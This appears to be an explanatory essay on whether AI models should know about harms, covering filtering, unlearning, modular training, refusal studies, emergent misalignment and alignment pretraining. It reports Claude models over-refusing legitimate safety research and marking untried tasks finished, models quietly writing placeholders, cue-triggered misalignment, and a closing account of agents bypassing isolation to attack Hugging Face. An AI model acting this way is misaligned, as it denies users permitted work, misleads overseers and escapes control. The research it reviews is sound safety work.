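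The refusal results fit the conjecture, since the model learned the right behaviour without the knowledge. But Rathi and Radford's explanation of them suggests dividing harms differently, by whether they have their own vocabulary. Medicine has many words that rarely appear elsewhere, whereas abusive posts consist mostly of common words, so a model trained on filtered text has seen those words but not the abusive ways of combining them.

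The two lines classify structuring differently. Knowledge of structuring is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so by the conjecture a developer could remove it without making the model behave worse. But a question about how to spread $27,000 over several deposits uses only ordinary words, so it would not be unfamiliar to a model trained without text about structuring. That model might not learn to decline the question or pass it to a compliance officer. Neither team tested a harm of this kind, so their results don't settle whether filtering would be safe for fraud.

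### Removing knowledge after training

Retraining a large model without some subject is expensive, so researchers have also developed unlearning, which tries to remove the subject from a finished model. "The WMDP Benchmark" (2024) introduced one of the best-known methods, RMU, alongside its questions. RMU trains the model so that its internal activity on text about the unwanted subject moves towards a random pattern, while its activity on other text stays much the same.

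Unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. Rathi and Radford used RMU, an unlearning method, to suppress medical knowledge. Their largest model recovered with about a thirteenth of the further training needed by a model trained without medical words, although the unlearned model had at first appeared to have less medical knowledge. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a different method that trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. Further training on a small sample reversed most of its effect.

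Unlearning can also damage knowledge the developer wants to keep. O'Brien and colleagues left one prominent method out of their comparison partly because earlier studies found it made models less fluent and worse at other tasks. Knowledge of subjects closely related to the unwanted one is especially at risk, because these subjects depend on many of the same facts.

Filtering one subject out of training data can also weaken a model's knowledge of related subjects. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, removing medical words slightly lowered the largest models' scores on biology questions but not on other science. Removing whole documents did more damage to biology for the same loss of medical knowledge, because a document removed for a few medical sentences may be mostly about biology.

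Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to remove biology knowledge from models trained on English Wikipedia. A weak filter removed only the articles classified as biology, which left in any biology that other articles contained. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

Filters also remove documents by mistake. Shilov and colleagues note that a filter from the *Deep Ignorance* study caught 98% of the documents it targeted, but only 44% of the documents it removed were targets. A wrongly removed document stays out of the model unless somebody notices the mistake and retrains the model. The study's benchmarks showed no general decline, but the study's researchers acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

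### Several models from one training run

A developer can also train a model on everything but confine the sensitive knowledge to a part of the network that it can switch off. Shilov and colleagues reserved some of a network's parameters for biology and treated each piece of training text in one of three ways:

- For text about biology, the whole network made predictions, but training adjusted only the reserved parameters.
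- For text that was clearly about something else, the researchers switched the reserved parameters off and trained the rest.
- For text that the classifier was unsure about, training adjusted the whole network as usual.

After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero. In a model with 254 million parameters, this removed more knowledge of biology than either filter did for the same loss of other knowledge, including knowledge of nearby subjects. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. Restoring the knowledge of biology took about seven times as much further training as it did after RMU, and about as much as after the strict filter.

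Confining knowledge to reserved parameters also reduces the harm from labelling mistakes. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine Spanish to the reserved parameters. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled, so training on them could adjust any part of the network. These stories still changed mainly the reserved parameters, which had already begun to specialise in Spanish. If a filter had missed the same stories, the model would have learned from them as it does from any other text.

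Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects. They added four small modules alongside the main part of each layer of the network, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They trained each module mainly on text about its own subject. Because a developer can switch each module on or off separately, one training run gives $2^4 = 16$ versions of the model. A developer who used filtering instead would have to train 16 models to get the same versions.

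The researchers scored each version on a subject by the fraction of full training that an ordinary model, trained on all the text, needed to predict that subject equally well. A version that scores 1 has lost nothing, and one that scores 0.5 is only as good as the ordinary model was halfway through training. In a test on children's stories, a model scored 0.99 on stories about alien encounters, whose module was on, and 0.61 on stories about deadlines, whose module was off. Filtering gave 0.99 and 0.65 on the same two topics.

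A score of 0.61 is far from total ignorance, because much of what a model needs to predict a story about a deadline is general knowledge of English and stories, which it can learn from the other topics. On the technical subjects, both modules and filtering removed knowledge more completely as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues suggest that larger models depend more on subject-specific knowledge, which they can't learn from other text. Defenders may therefore lose more as models get bigger, as with the filtered protein models. The trend is less certain at the two largest sizes, because the researchers trained each of those models only once.

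Modules also worked well when labels were missing. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training text, the average score on switched-off subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. This matters because developers can't expect to find every document about a dangerous subject in web text.

Such a model would largely solve the problem that arises when a red-teaming model shares its pretraining with the public model. The developer could switch the cybersecurity module on for its red team and off for the public. It could also give a bank's security staff a version with the cybersecurity module but without the virology one.

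The developer can't give the security staff only the defensive part of the module. A module that has learned how to attack software will also have learned much of how to repair it. Roland and colleagues accept that perhaps no method of this kind can separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

The researchers also measured only how well the models predicted text, and they don't know whether post-training would weaken the separation between modules. No one has yet tested whether the public version, with its module switched off, could still recognise a cyberattack. The results on medicine suggest it might notice that a question was about computer security but struggle to tell an attack from a repair.

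## Models that understand harm but decline to work with it

A model that refuses to explain how an intruder might get into a bank's computers is no more use to the bank's security staff than one that never learned. But a developer can lift a refusal for chosen users without retraining the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as the same neural network with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 allows more of that work, but Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. If Fable 5.1 blocks a request that Mythos 5.1 would answer, it isn't because Fable 5.1 lacks the knowledge.

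A model that represents harm only crudely may refuse defenders because their requests resemble an attacker's.

### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams protect working computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests for help that came from the competition and the responses of three models from 2024. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, even though every student had permission to do the work. The refusal rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3.

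The researchers checked whether each request contained any of 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload". They also checked for statements of authorisation, such as mentions of the competition or the "blue team", the usual name for the defenders. Models refused more often when either was present.

| Feature of the request | Refused when present | Refused when absent |
|---|---|---|
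| Attack vocabulary | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| Statement of authorisation | 21.8% | 11.6% |

Models refused half of the requests that had both features, but the published rates imply that there were only about ten of these.

The highest refusal rate, 43.8%, was for system hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it harder to break into. Models refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malware and none about reading logs.

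All these rates come from a program that searched each response for phrases typical of a refusal. One phrase was "potentially malicious", so the program would have counted a full, helpful answer that described a file that way as a refusal. This makes the malware figure especially doubtful. Three of the researchers read 200 responses and judged 35% of them to be refusals, while the program flagged 50%. The researchers and the program agreed on 80% of the responses. Together, these figures imply that about a third of the program's flags were wrong and that 5% of the responses it didn't flag were refusals. If these error rates held for all 2,390 requests, the overall refusal rate would stay near 12%, but attack vocabulary would double the rate instead of nearly tripling it.

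Attack vocabulary can't explain most of the refusals. The published rates imply that only about 5% of requests contained an attack word, and that about 250 of the 291 refusals were of requests that contained none. Campbell and colleagues also trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored these programs on the measure that Han and colleagues used for anomaly detectors, where guessing scores 50%. A program given only information about attack words and authorisation scored 57%, while one given a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 83%. The researchers suspect that the models refuse whatever resembles harmful requests, but they acknowledge that they haven't established what the resemblance consists of.

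The effect of authorisation has more direct support. Campbell and colleagues took requests that had been refused and had them rewritten without statements of authorisation. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In one request, a student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train competitors. Llama 3.3 refused the original but helped after the rewrite replaced "competition" with "challenge" and left out the mention of "cyber athletes". Part of the fall in refusals may be due to chance, because a model may answer a request it previously refused even if the wording hasn't changed, and the researchers don't report resubmitting the original requests.

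No one appears to have published a repeat of the competition study with 2026 models, but tests in another field have found similar refusals in models newer than the ones in that study.

### Refusals of safety research

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. They used a more realistic version of Petri to have each model act as a research assistant inside an AI company. They varied the aim of the research, the task, whether the assistant itself was the model to be changed, and whether it worked alone or with a user.

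Tests of four models found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do the research. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. The aim of the research mattered most. The two Claude 4.5 models refused to help change a model's values or reduce its self-preservation much more often than they refused ordinary projects, such as improving a model's mathematics. It made no overall difference whether the assistant itself was the model to be changed.

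Some of the refused projects aimed to fix known failures. For example, Anthropic had found using Petri that models tended to report harmless conduct. The models that refused sometimes objected that an AI should be able to report wrongdoing when it thought this appropriate.

Refusals may be harder to notice when a model works alone. The researchers gave the models a tool for signalling that a task was finished, and the two models with the most refusals used it without attempting the task. In a real company, another program might then treat the work as done. Campbell and colleagues raise the same concern about automated cyber defence, where a system could remain exposed after an agent reports success.

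Anthropic reproduced these refusals using a set of reasonable requests for help with safety research, in which users described their background and their project. The Claude 4.5 models refused around 60% of the requests. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had tried to improve in this respect, refused 14%. The company found that the models were overreacting to patterns common in jailbreaks, such as users justifying a request in advance. This fits the finding from the competition that requests with statements of authorisation were refused more often.

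In one example, a user asked Opus 4.6 to make test questions look like ordinary use so that the model being tested wouldn't recognise them as tests. Opus 4.6 refused, saying this would undermine safety testing, although the change was meant to make the tests more informative. Anthropic found that internal activity patterns associated with harmful and deceptive requests appeared while Opus 4.6 was still processing the request. Opus 4.6 had represented the deception in the plan but not what the deception would achieve.

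A low average refusal rate can hide problems like this. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's results, reports that Opus 4.5 refused only 0.23% of harmless requests in a general test. Yet Opus 4.5 was among the Claude 4.5 models that refused around 60% of the safety-research requests. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models, but neither this result nor the 0.23% figure shows how often a particular group of defenders gets help.

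*Refusals that could become catastrophic* argues that the problem could become serious once AI does most AI research. If a company found that its models had bad values and needed those same models to do the retraining, a refusal could prevent the repair. In a one-day test, three Claude 4.5 models usually refused to help give an AI very different values, while other developers' models usually helped. But when asked to train a model never to refuse, those other models often wrote placeholders instead of harmful examples, which would probably have spoiled the training without an open refusal. These rates are rough because the test used only three wordings for each change and one response per wording. The paper predicts that companies will keep a backup AI that doesn't refuse, much as they already use helpful-only models to write tests.

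### Playing a villain

A defender may want a model to play an adversary, for example so that bank staff can practise questioning a fraudster. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well leading models play fictional characters. They chose 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and gave the model a profile of each character and a scene to continue. A language model judged the result and deducted points for behaviour that didn't fit the character. The table shows the average scores and how common each level was in the larger collection the characters came from.

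| Moral level | Average score | Share of collection |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 | 23.6% |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 46.3% |
| Egoists | 2.71 | 27.5% |
| Villains | 2.62 | 2.6% |

When models played villains, hypocritical, deceitful and selfish characters lost the most points in the researchers' ranking of villainous traits, and manipulative ones also lost many. In one scene, two scheming rulers try to outwit each other. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match with physical threats, while GLM-4.6, the model that played villains best, kept the rulers calculating and mostly in character.

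A shouting match would be poor practice for bank staff, because an employee hiding $27,000 in stolen cash would probably be polite and have a plausible story. It would also be a misleading example for a fraud detector trained on simulated thieves. But the test measured acting rather than planning, so a model that writes unconvincing dialogue for a schemer might still be able to predict what a fraudster would do next.

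Yi and colleagues blame safety training for the decline in models' scores from playing paragons to playing villains. They point out that Claude Opus 4.1 ranked near the top for general conversation but 16th of 18 at playing villains. However, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 Fast both scored 0.75 lower as villains than as paragons, and Yi and colleagues don't single out Grok 4 Fast as strongly safety-trained.

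A lack of examples might explain some of the difficulty with villains, who are rare in the collection. It is less convincing for egoists, whom models played much worse than paragons even though egoists are slightly more common in the collection. Both points assume that the collection resembles the fiction in the models' training data, which the study doesn't establish.

Some villains may also be hard to portray for reasons unrelated to either explanation. Villains described as loyal lost more points than those described as manipulative, although loyalty doesn't conflict with safety training. A better test would compare how a safety-trained model and a helpful-only version of it play the same characters. Yi and colleagues didn't make that comparison, so their results don't show whether safety training caused the decline.

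### The case for refusing

Campbell and colleagues knew that everyone in the competition had permission to be there. A model asked for a program that tries default passwords across a network usually has no reliable information about who is asking, and an attacker can claim to be authorised as easily as a student can.

A claim of authorisation may even be a reason for suspicion. Suppose 100 attackers and 900 defenders make a request, and 60 of the attackers and 90 of the defenders say they are authorised. Then 40% of the people who say so are attackers, compared with 10% of everyone asking. In that case, a model would be right to become more cautious on reading the claim. The competition data can't show whether real users behave like this, because they contain no requests from attackers.

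A wrong answer can also do far more harm than a refusal. Let $q$ be the share of people making a request who are attackers, $b$ the benefit of an answer to each defender, and $h$ the extra harm that each attacker could do with it. Refusing everyone is better on average when

$$q\,h > (1-q)\,b.$$

If helping an honest person has a benefit of $b = 1$ and helping an attacker does harm of $h = 99$, refusing is better whenever more than 1% of the people asking are attackers. A model could therefore be right to refuse a request even when nearly everyone who makes it is honest.

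Campbell and colleagues object that attackers can use models without safeguards, while defenders in most organisations must use safeguarded ones. If an attacker could get the same answer elsewhere, $h$ is close to zero and the refusal hurts only defenders. This is a good reason to answer simple requests that many models can handle. The objection is weaker for work that only the most capable models can do, if their developers restrict access to them.

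### Judging the request or the person

Developers could refuse fewer defenders by estimating $b$ and $h$ more accurately for each request, or by checking who is asking so that $q$ is lower.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose the first approach in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. Experts rate what a request would accomplish and ignore the user's stated purpose. They consider how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer would supply, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests.

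Their example of a request to examine a company's code shows how the first rating changes. Searching for unused code contributes nothing to an attack, and searching for common security weaknesses contributes a little. Writing a program to exploit those weaknesses is the main technical work, and finding targets and running the program against them completes most of the attack. A developer could have its model start refusing at any of these points, depending on how much risk the developer accepts.

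The proposal addresses a real inconsistency. Linder and colleagues wrote two requests for the same actions, including copying files that might contain passwords and deleting records of the access. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other because the introductions differed. A rule based on content would treat both alike. It would also ignore statements of authorisation, so making them would neither help nor hurt users. Campbell and colleagues, by contrast, want models to reason about a user's intent, which Linder and colleagues consider impossible to infer reliably from the request alone.

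Content rules can still block many defenders. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary by Irregular, the security company where most of the researchers work, describes a strict policy that allows only low-risk requests that offer at least a moderate benefit for defence. Irregular acknowledges that this policy would probably block many legitimate requests. An attacker could also divide a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, as happened in the GTG-1002 incident. The framework rates each request separately, so detecting this would require another safeguard that assesses the requests together.

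There is little evidence that content rules would help defenders in practice. The framework relies on experts to rate requests by hand, and a developer would need to train software to do this before using it at scale. The closest evidence is from the competition study, where removing statements of authorisation reduced refusals. However, that experiment changed the requests rather than the rule for judging them.

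Anthropic already checks some users' roles and relaxes the biology safeguards on Mythos 5.1 for those it has verified. In September 2026 it planned to do the same for cybersecurity. The public version still blocks some harmless work because Anthropic chose a wider margin of safety. Verification matters more if models accept users' claims too easily, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify.

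Verifying someone's role shows who they are but not what they will do with the answer. The employee with the stolen cash works for the bank, so he could pass an employment check and ask how to avoid the bank's monitoring. The bank could record such questions and allow them only from its compliance team, which would exclude him unless he was on that team.

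## Whether modelling harm makes a system more likely to cause it

Checking who is asking keeps a model's knowledge from people who would misuse it, but it doesn't stop the model from acting on that knowledge itself. If learning about harmful plans made a model more likely to adopt them, developers would have a reason to withhold that knowledge from it even if every user were honest.

### An AI that can't model minds

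Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed an AI of this kind and called it a "behaviorist genie", where a genie is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. According to *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, the designers would prevent the genie from modelling minds in more detail than an approved set of models allows. The entry compares it to the followers of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who avoided discussing people's inner mental lives. At the bank, such an AI might learn that a second deposit of $9,000 often follows the first, but it could not work out what the employee believes about the reporting limit or what he would do if a manager questioned him.

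The restriction is meant to reduce four dangers. An AI that can't model its programmers should be bad at deceiving them, because reliable deception requires predicting what they will notice and believe. An AI that understands AI minds could use that understanding to improve itself, perhaps repeatedly. A very detailed model of a person might be conscious, and the AI could then mistreat it, which Arbital calls "mindcrime". An AI that reasons about a hostile superintelligence elsewhere in the universe might let that imagined adversary influence its behaviour.

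A behaviourist genie could still understand physical objects and technology extremely well, which Yudkowsky thought would be enough for some very important achievements. It could also do several of the defensive jobs that don't require modelling an adversary's mind, such as checking the proof about two-person payments, predicting how an antibiotic affects a blood thinner, or running a program on varied inputs until something breaks. It would be poor at predicting a thief who changes his method when the bank changes its rules.

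Yudkowsky conceded that the restriction is very severe. An AI that can't model people has trouble learning what they value or what they mean by an instruction, and its designers would still have to solve most of the other problems of making a genie safe. They would also need a way to tell whenever the AI was modelling a person, including when it modelled something that people partly affect, such as bank deposits, prices or traffic.

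Arbital suggests two ways to build the genie. The AI could detect when a problem was starting to involve minds and switch to the approved models. Alternatively, the designers could use only algorithms they understand, keep the AI from modifying itself, and have people approve each new subject it models. The second method requires constant human attention, and people could not keep up with an AI that tried to model a new subject every second.

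A commenter on the entry thinks it improbable that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also argues that if an AI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way. This second objection is hard to answer, because a genie that would manipulate its programmers if it understood them is safe only while the restriction holds.

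### Whether an audit stays independent

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant gave a more practical reason to avoid modelling people. Suppose an AI designs a transport system for a new city, and people inspect the design before they build it. If the AI knows a lot about transport and little about people, a design that looks good to the inspectors probably is good. If the AI also has an accurate model of what the inspectors approve of, it may produce a design that is better at winning their approval than at serving the city.

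Suppose, for illustration, that half of the AI's designs are good and 90% of the good ones pass inspection. If 20% of the bad ones also pass, about 82% of the designs that pass are good. If a model of the inspectors helps the AI get 80% of its bad designs through, that figure falls to 53%, barely better than the 50% the city would get without inspecting.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about programming mistakes. A mistake that reverses an AI's goal is likely to have worse results if the goal concerns human preferences than if it concerns abstract puzzles. They described an AI that models people as very close in design to one that manipulates them, because the information that helps an AI predict a person's mistakes also helps it exploit those mistakes.

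"Close" could mean that a system that does one is likely to start doing the other, or that an observer would struggle to tell which it was doing. The second meaning makes the argument more credible. An overseer who looks inside an AI and finds a detailed model of its users can't easily tell whether the AI uses the model to help them or to fool them. If the overseer expected the AI to think only about physics, any such model would be a warning sign.

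The main reply is that developers who avoid human models also give up some human supervision. When people comment on an AI's reasoning as well as its final answers, the AI learns a great deal about them, but their comments might prevent more harm than that knowledge makes possible. Another reply is that how much an AI needs to know about people depends more on its task than on its training method. An AI that designs materials needs to know little about people however its developer trains it, while one that sells insurance needs to know a lot.

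Kumar and Garrabrant accepted that the case was not decisive. They noted that even a transport system serves people, so it is hard to specify the task without modelling them. They also noted that an AI is much more likely to develop human models if it learns from human text than if it learns in an artificial world. Large language models learn from human text, so the practical question for them is whether an AI that already represents harmful plans can reliably avoid adopting them.

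### Understanding an act and being unable to choose it

Some people fully understand a harmful act and still could not do it. Harry Frankfurt's *Rationality and the Unthinkable* discusses actions that a person has the strength, knowledge and opportunity to perform but can't bring himself to, sometimes even after concluding that the action would be best. Frankfurt distinguished this from a phobia or an addiction by the person's attitude to it. Someone with a phobia usually wants to be rid of it, whereas someone who finds betrayal unthinkable doesn't want to become able to betray.

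Bernard Williams made a related distinction in *Moral Incapacity*. A clerk who is afraid of heights might try to climb a ladder and fail, whereas a clerk who could never rob a customer doesn't try, because she concludes "I can't" when she considers what the robbery would involve. On Williams's account, she cannot rob the customer knowingly, but she might still help a thief if nobody told her what a transfer was for.

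Keeping a system ignorant of harmful plans can make it easier to misuse. A person's moral incapacity to commit fraud can stop her only if she recognises the fraud, so removing her knowledge of fraud would make her easier to draw into committing it. Similarly, a model that can't recognise a harmful plan would be easier to use for a harmful task that is split into harmless-looking pieces.

To have this structure, an AI would need to represent a harmful plan, fail to choose it because of what the plan involves, and keep failing to choose it as circumstances change. A neural network gives different answers on different occasions, so "unable" can only mean that the chance of a harmful choice is negligible in every situation the network will meet. Tests can't establish that directly. If a model gives no harmful answers in $n$ independent trials, its true rate on those questions could still, with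 95% confidence, be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 800 answers, this is about 0.4%. The calculation also says nothing about questions that the test left out.

Frankfurt's condition is even harder for a neural network to meet. A person who finds an act unthinkable resists becoming someone who could do it, but developers can change a model's behaviour with a fairly small amount of further training, however it behaved before.

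### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered such a change after training GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws.

Researchers trained a model on answers that contained flawed code. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't warn about them. The model then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code, including dangerous medical advice and praise for Nazis. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

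The usual test asks a model eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and another model judges the answers. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the original rate of misaligned answers as 20%, rising to 65% when the questions resembled programming tasks.

The original study also trained a model on requests for insecure code that gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. The coding answers were the same as before, so this model learned just as much about writing insecure code, but it gave almost no harmful answers to the standard questions. Learning to write the code therefore can't explain the misalignment by itself. Betley and colleagues suggested that a teacher's request gives the model an innocent explanation for writing insecure code, whereas slipping flaws into a stranger's program suggests malice.

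Other researchers have repeated the main result, though its strength varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that GPT-4o did worse on all six tests after training on insecure code, and its result on a test of deception worsened the most, by 23.1 percentage points. It also cites an earlier study that found no effect in Qwen3-32B. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two larger Qwen models, and found that alignment fell in all four.

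### A model that answers everything

Studying helpful-only models is another way to separate knowledge of harm from harmful conduct. If being willing to work with harmful plans led a model to adopt them, these models should behave badly in general.

To test this, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI put 44 questions to a helpful-only version of GPT-4o and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). About 7% did, but these came from a few narrow areas, such as dangerous advice to a vulnerable user, and the model showed no general misalignment.

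Wang and colleagues then trained the helpful-only model and the ordinary GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Both became broadly misaligned to a similar degree. For example, after training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers from o3-mini, a reasoning model. The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the version with safety training. A helpful-only model may therefore behave acceptably until its developer rewards bad behaviour, and then deteriorate faster than one with safety training.

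The researchers also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into many simpler patterns, to compare the model before and after the harmful training. One pattern, which they called the "toxic persona", had become more active. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better.

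The original model therefore already represented a malicious character without behaving like one, which is the distinction Pollack's definition assumes between representing a plan and adopting it. But the result also supports Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about closeness. The ordinary and malicious versions of GPT-4o differed partly in how active one existing pattern was, and a narrow set of bad examples was enough to make it more active. The pattern is also useful for defence, because it distinguished the misaligned models from the others, sometimes before the misalignment appeared in their answers.

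### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Wang and colleagues found that training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues asked whether such repairs remove the misalignment or confine it to situations that resemble the harmful training.

The researchers repeated the standard questions with small changes. They told models trained on insecure code to format their answers like part of a program. They told models trained on the teaching version that the question was to prepare for a class and for legitimate purposes only. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

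| Training | Model | Standard questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0 | 7.1% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4o | Near 0 | 0.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near 0 | 0.4% |

The teaching cue did not cause the harmful answers by itself, because a version of GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost none with the same cue. So the innocent explanation had partly hidden the problem in GPT-4.1, whereas it had removed nearly all of it in GPT-4o, the model in the original study.

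The cue does not have to involve code. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to the ordinary questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful, although the question had nothing to do with recipes.

Another repair, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that explains the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to become malicious in general. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction that described it as a malicious assistant. This worked on the standard questions, but later instructions as innocent as telling the model to seek the truth could bring the misalignment back. In a different experiment, an instruction that meant the opposite of the training instruction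 also acted as a cue.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train Claude, which learns from its own answers, including its reasoning. Both conditions seem to make the technique more effective. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions instead of another model's, its rate of harmful answers under the original instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. In a similar test, including the reasoning reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. A change in format explains part of this reduction, since the rate was 6.3% when the researchers kept the format but left out the reasoning.

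All of these experiments used small amounts of training on written examples, and none used full reinforcement learning, so the rates may not carry over to commercial models. Defenders still have a problem, because when security staff use a model trained to write attacks for them, their prompts will contain cues from that training. A developer who tests the model only on general questions could miss the behaviour those cues trigger. Developers who know what was in the training data can build tests around it, but buyers of the finished model usually can't.

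### Stories about good and bad AI

The insecure-code experiments trained models to produce harmful material. Models learn most of what they know about harm by reading about it in pretraining, which might have a different effect. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using text about AI itself. They were concerned that a model that reads many stories about treacherous AI might learn that AIs behave treacherously.

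Researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The first was trained on ordinary text, and the second on ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Each model then acted as an AI assistant and chose between two actions, one of which was harmful but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown.

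The researchers based one set of questions on articles about AI safety and wrote the invented documents to match it. They based a second set on textbooks and kept it separate from the documents. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before post-training.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
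| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped on both sets, which is evidence for leaving out some descriptions of harm. But adding good examples helped far more, and combining the two did about as well as adding good examples alone. The good examples showed an AI that could do something harmful and explained why it chose not to. The model that behaved best had therefore been trained on many descriptions of harmful options, along with reasons for rejecting them.

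The evidence that bad stories do damage is weaker. The stories had no effect on the textbook questions. A rise from 45% to 51% also doesn't show that the model had come to prefer harmful actions, because a model that chose at random would score 50%. The test measures only which of two written options a small model selects, so it can't show what a more capable model would do if it had to construct the harmful option itself.

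Post-training changed the order of the models. On the article questions, with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples 9%. The model trained on stories of misaligned AI chose it less often than the ordinary model but more often than the one trained on good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target, as with toxic text. They also found that some other ways of adding the bad stories left a model worse after post-training, so the benefit isn't dependable.

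### Correcting harmful examples

If context matters more than exposure, a developer who finds harmful examples in the training data might do better to correct them than to delete them. Epifano (2026) compared the two approaches in *Correct, Don't Delete*, using the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The training data contained 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and the same number of ordinary conversations. Epifano either deleted some of the bad advice or had another model replace it with correct answers to the same questions.

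When the model was trained on the unaltered data, 28.5% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Deleting a quarter of the bad advice reduced this to 26.8%, a change that could be due to chance, while correcting the same quarter reduced it to 19.5%. Deleting half of the bad advice reduced it to 26.3%, and correcting half reduced it to 14.1%. Correction also improved the model's answers to new medical questions much more than deletion did.

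Dilution could explain part of the advantage of correcting bad answers over deleting them, but it can't explain all of it. Correcting an answer replaces a bad example with a good one, so it leaves a smaller share of bad advice in the data than deleting the answer would. Yet after Epifano deleted half of the bad advice, the remaining data were 33% bad and the model was misaligned 26.3% of the time. After he corrected a quarter of it instead, the data were 37.5% bad, but the model was misaligned only 19.5% of the time.

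The content of the replacement seemed to matter too. When a model reworded some of the bad answers but kept their advice, misalignment didn't fall. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers and adding the same number of correct answers to new medical questions gave a misalignment rate of 23.1%, between the rates for deletion and correction. Epifano inferred that correct medical advice helps wherever it appears, and that correcting the answers to the original questions helps further. The second inference is less certain because a repeat of the comparison did not clearly confirm it.

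The models were small and the main comparisons used three training runs for each treatment, but the advantage of correction reappeared with a second model and with bad financial advice. The study shows that deleting harmful examples can achieve little if similar ones remain, and that replacing them with corrected answers works better. It doesn't show that a model benefits from representing the harmful advice, because a corrected answer doesn't have to mention the mistake it replaces.

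### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a security test that required them to exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their capabilities. The agents bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, communicated through an unauthorised channel, and attacked outside systems in search of answers to the test.

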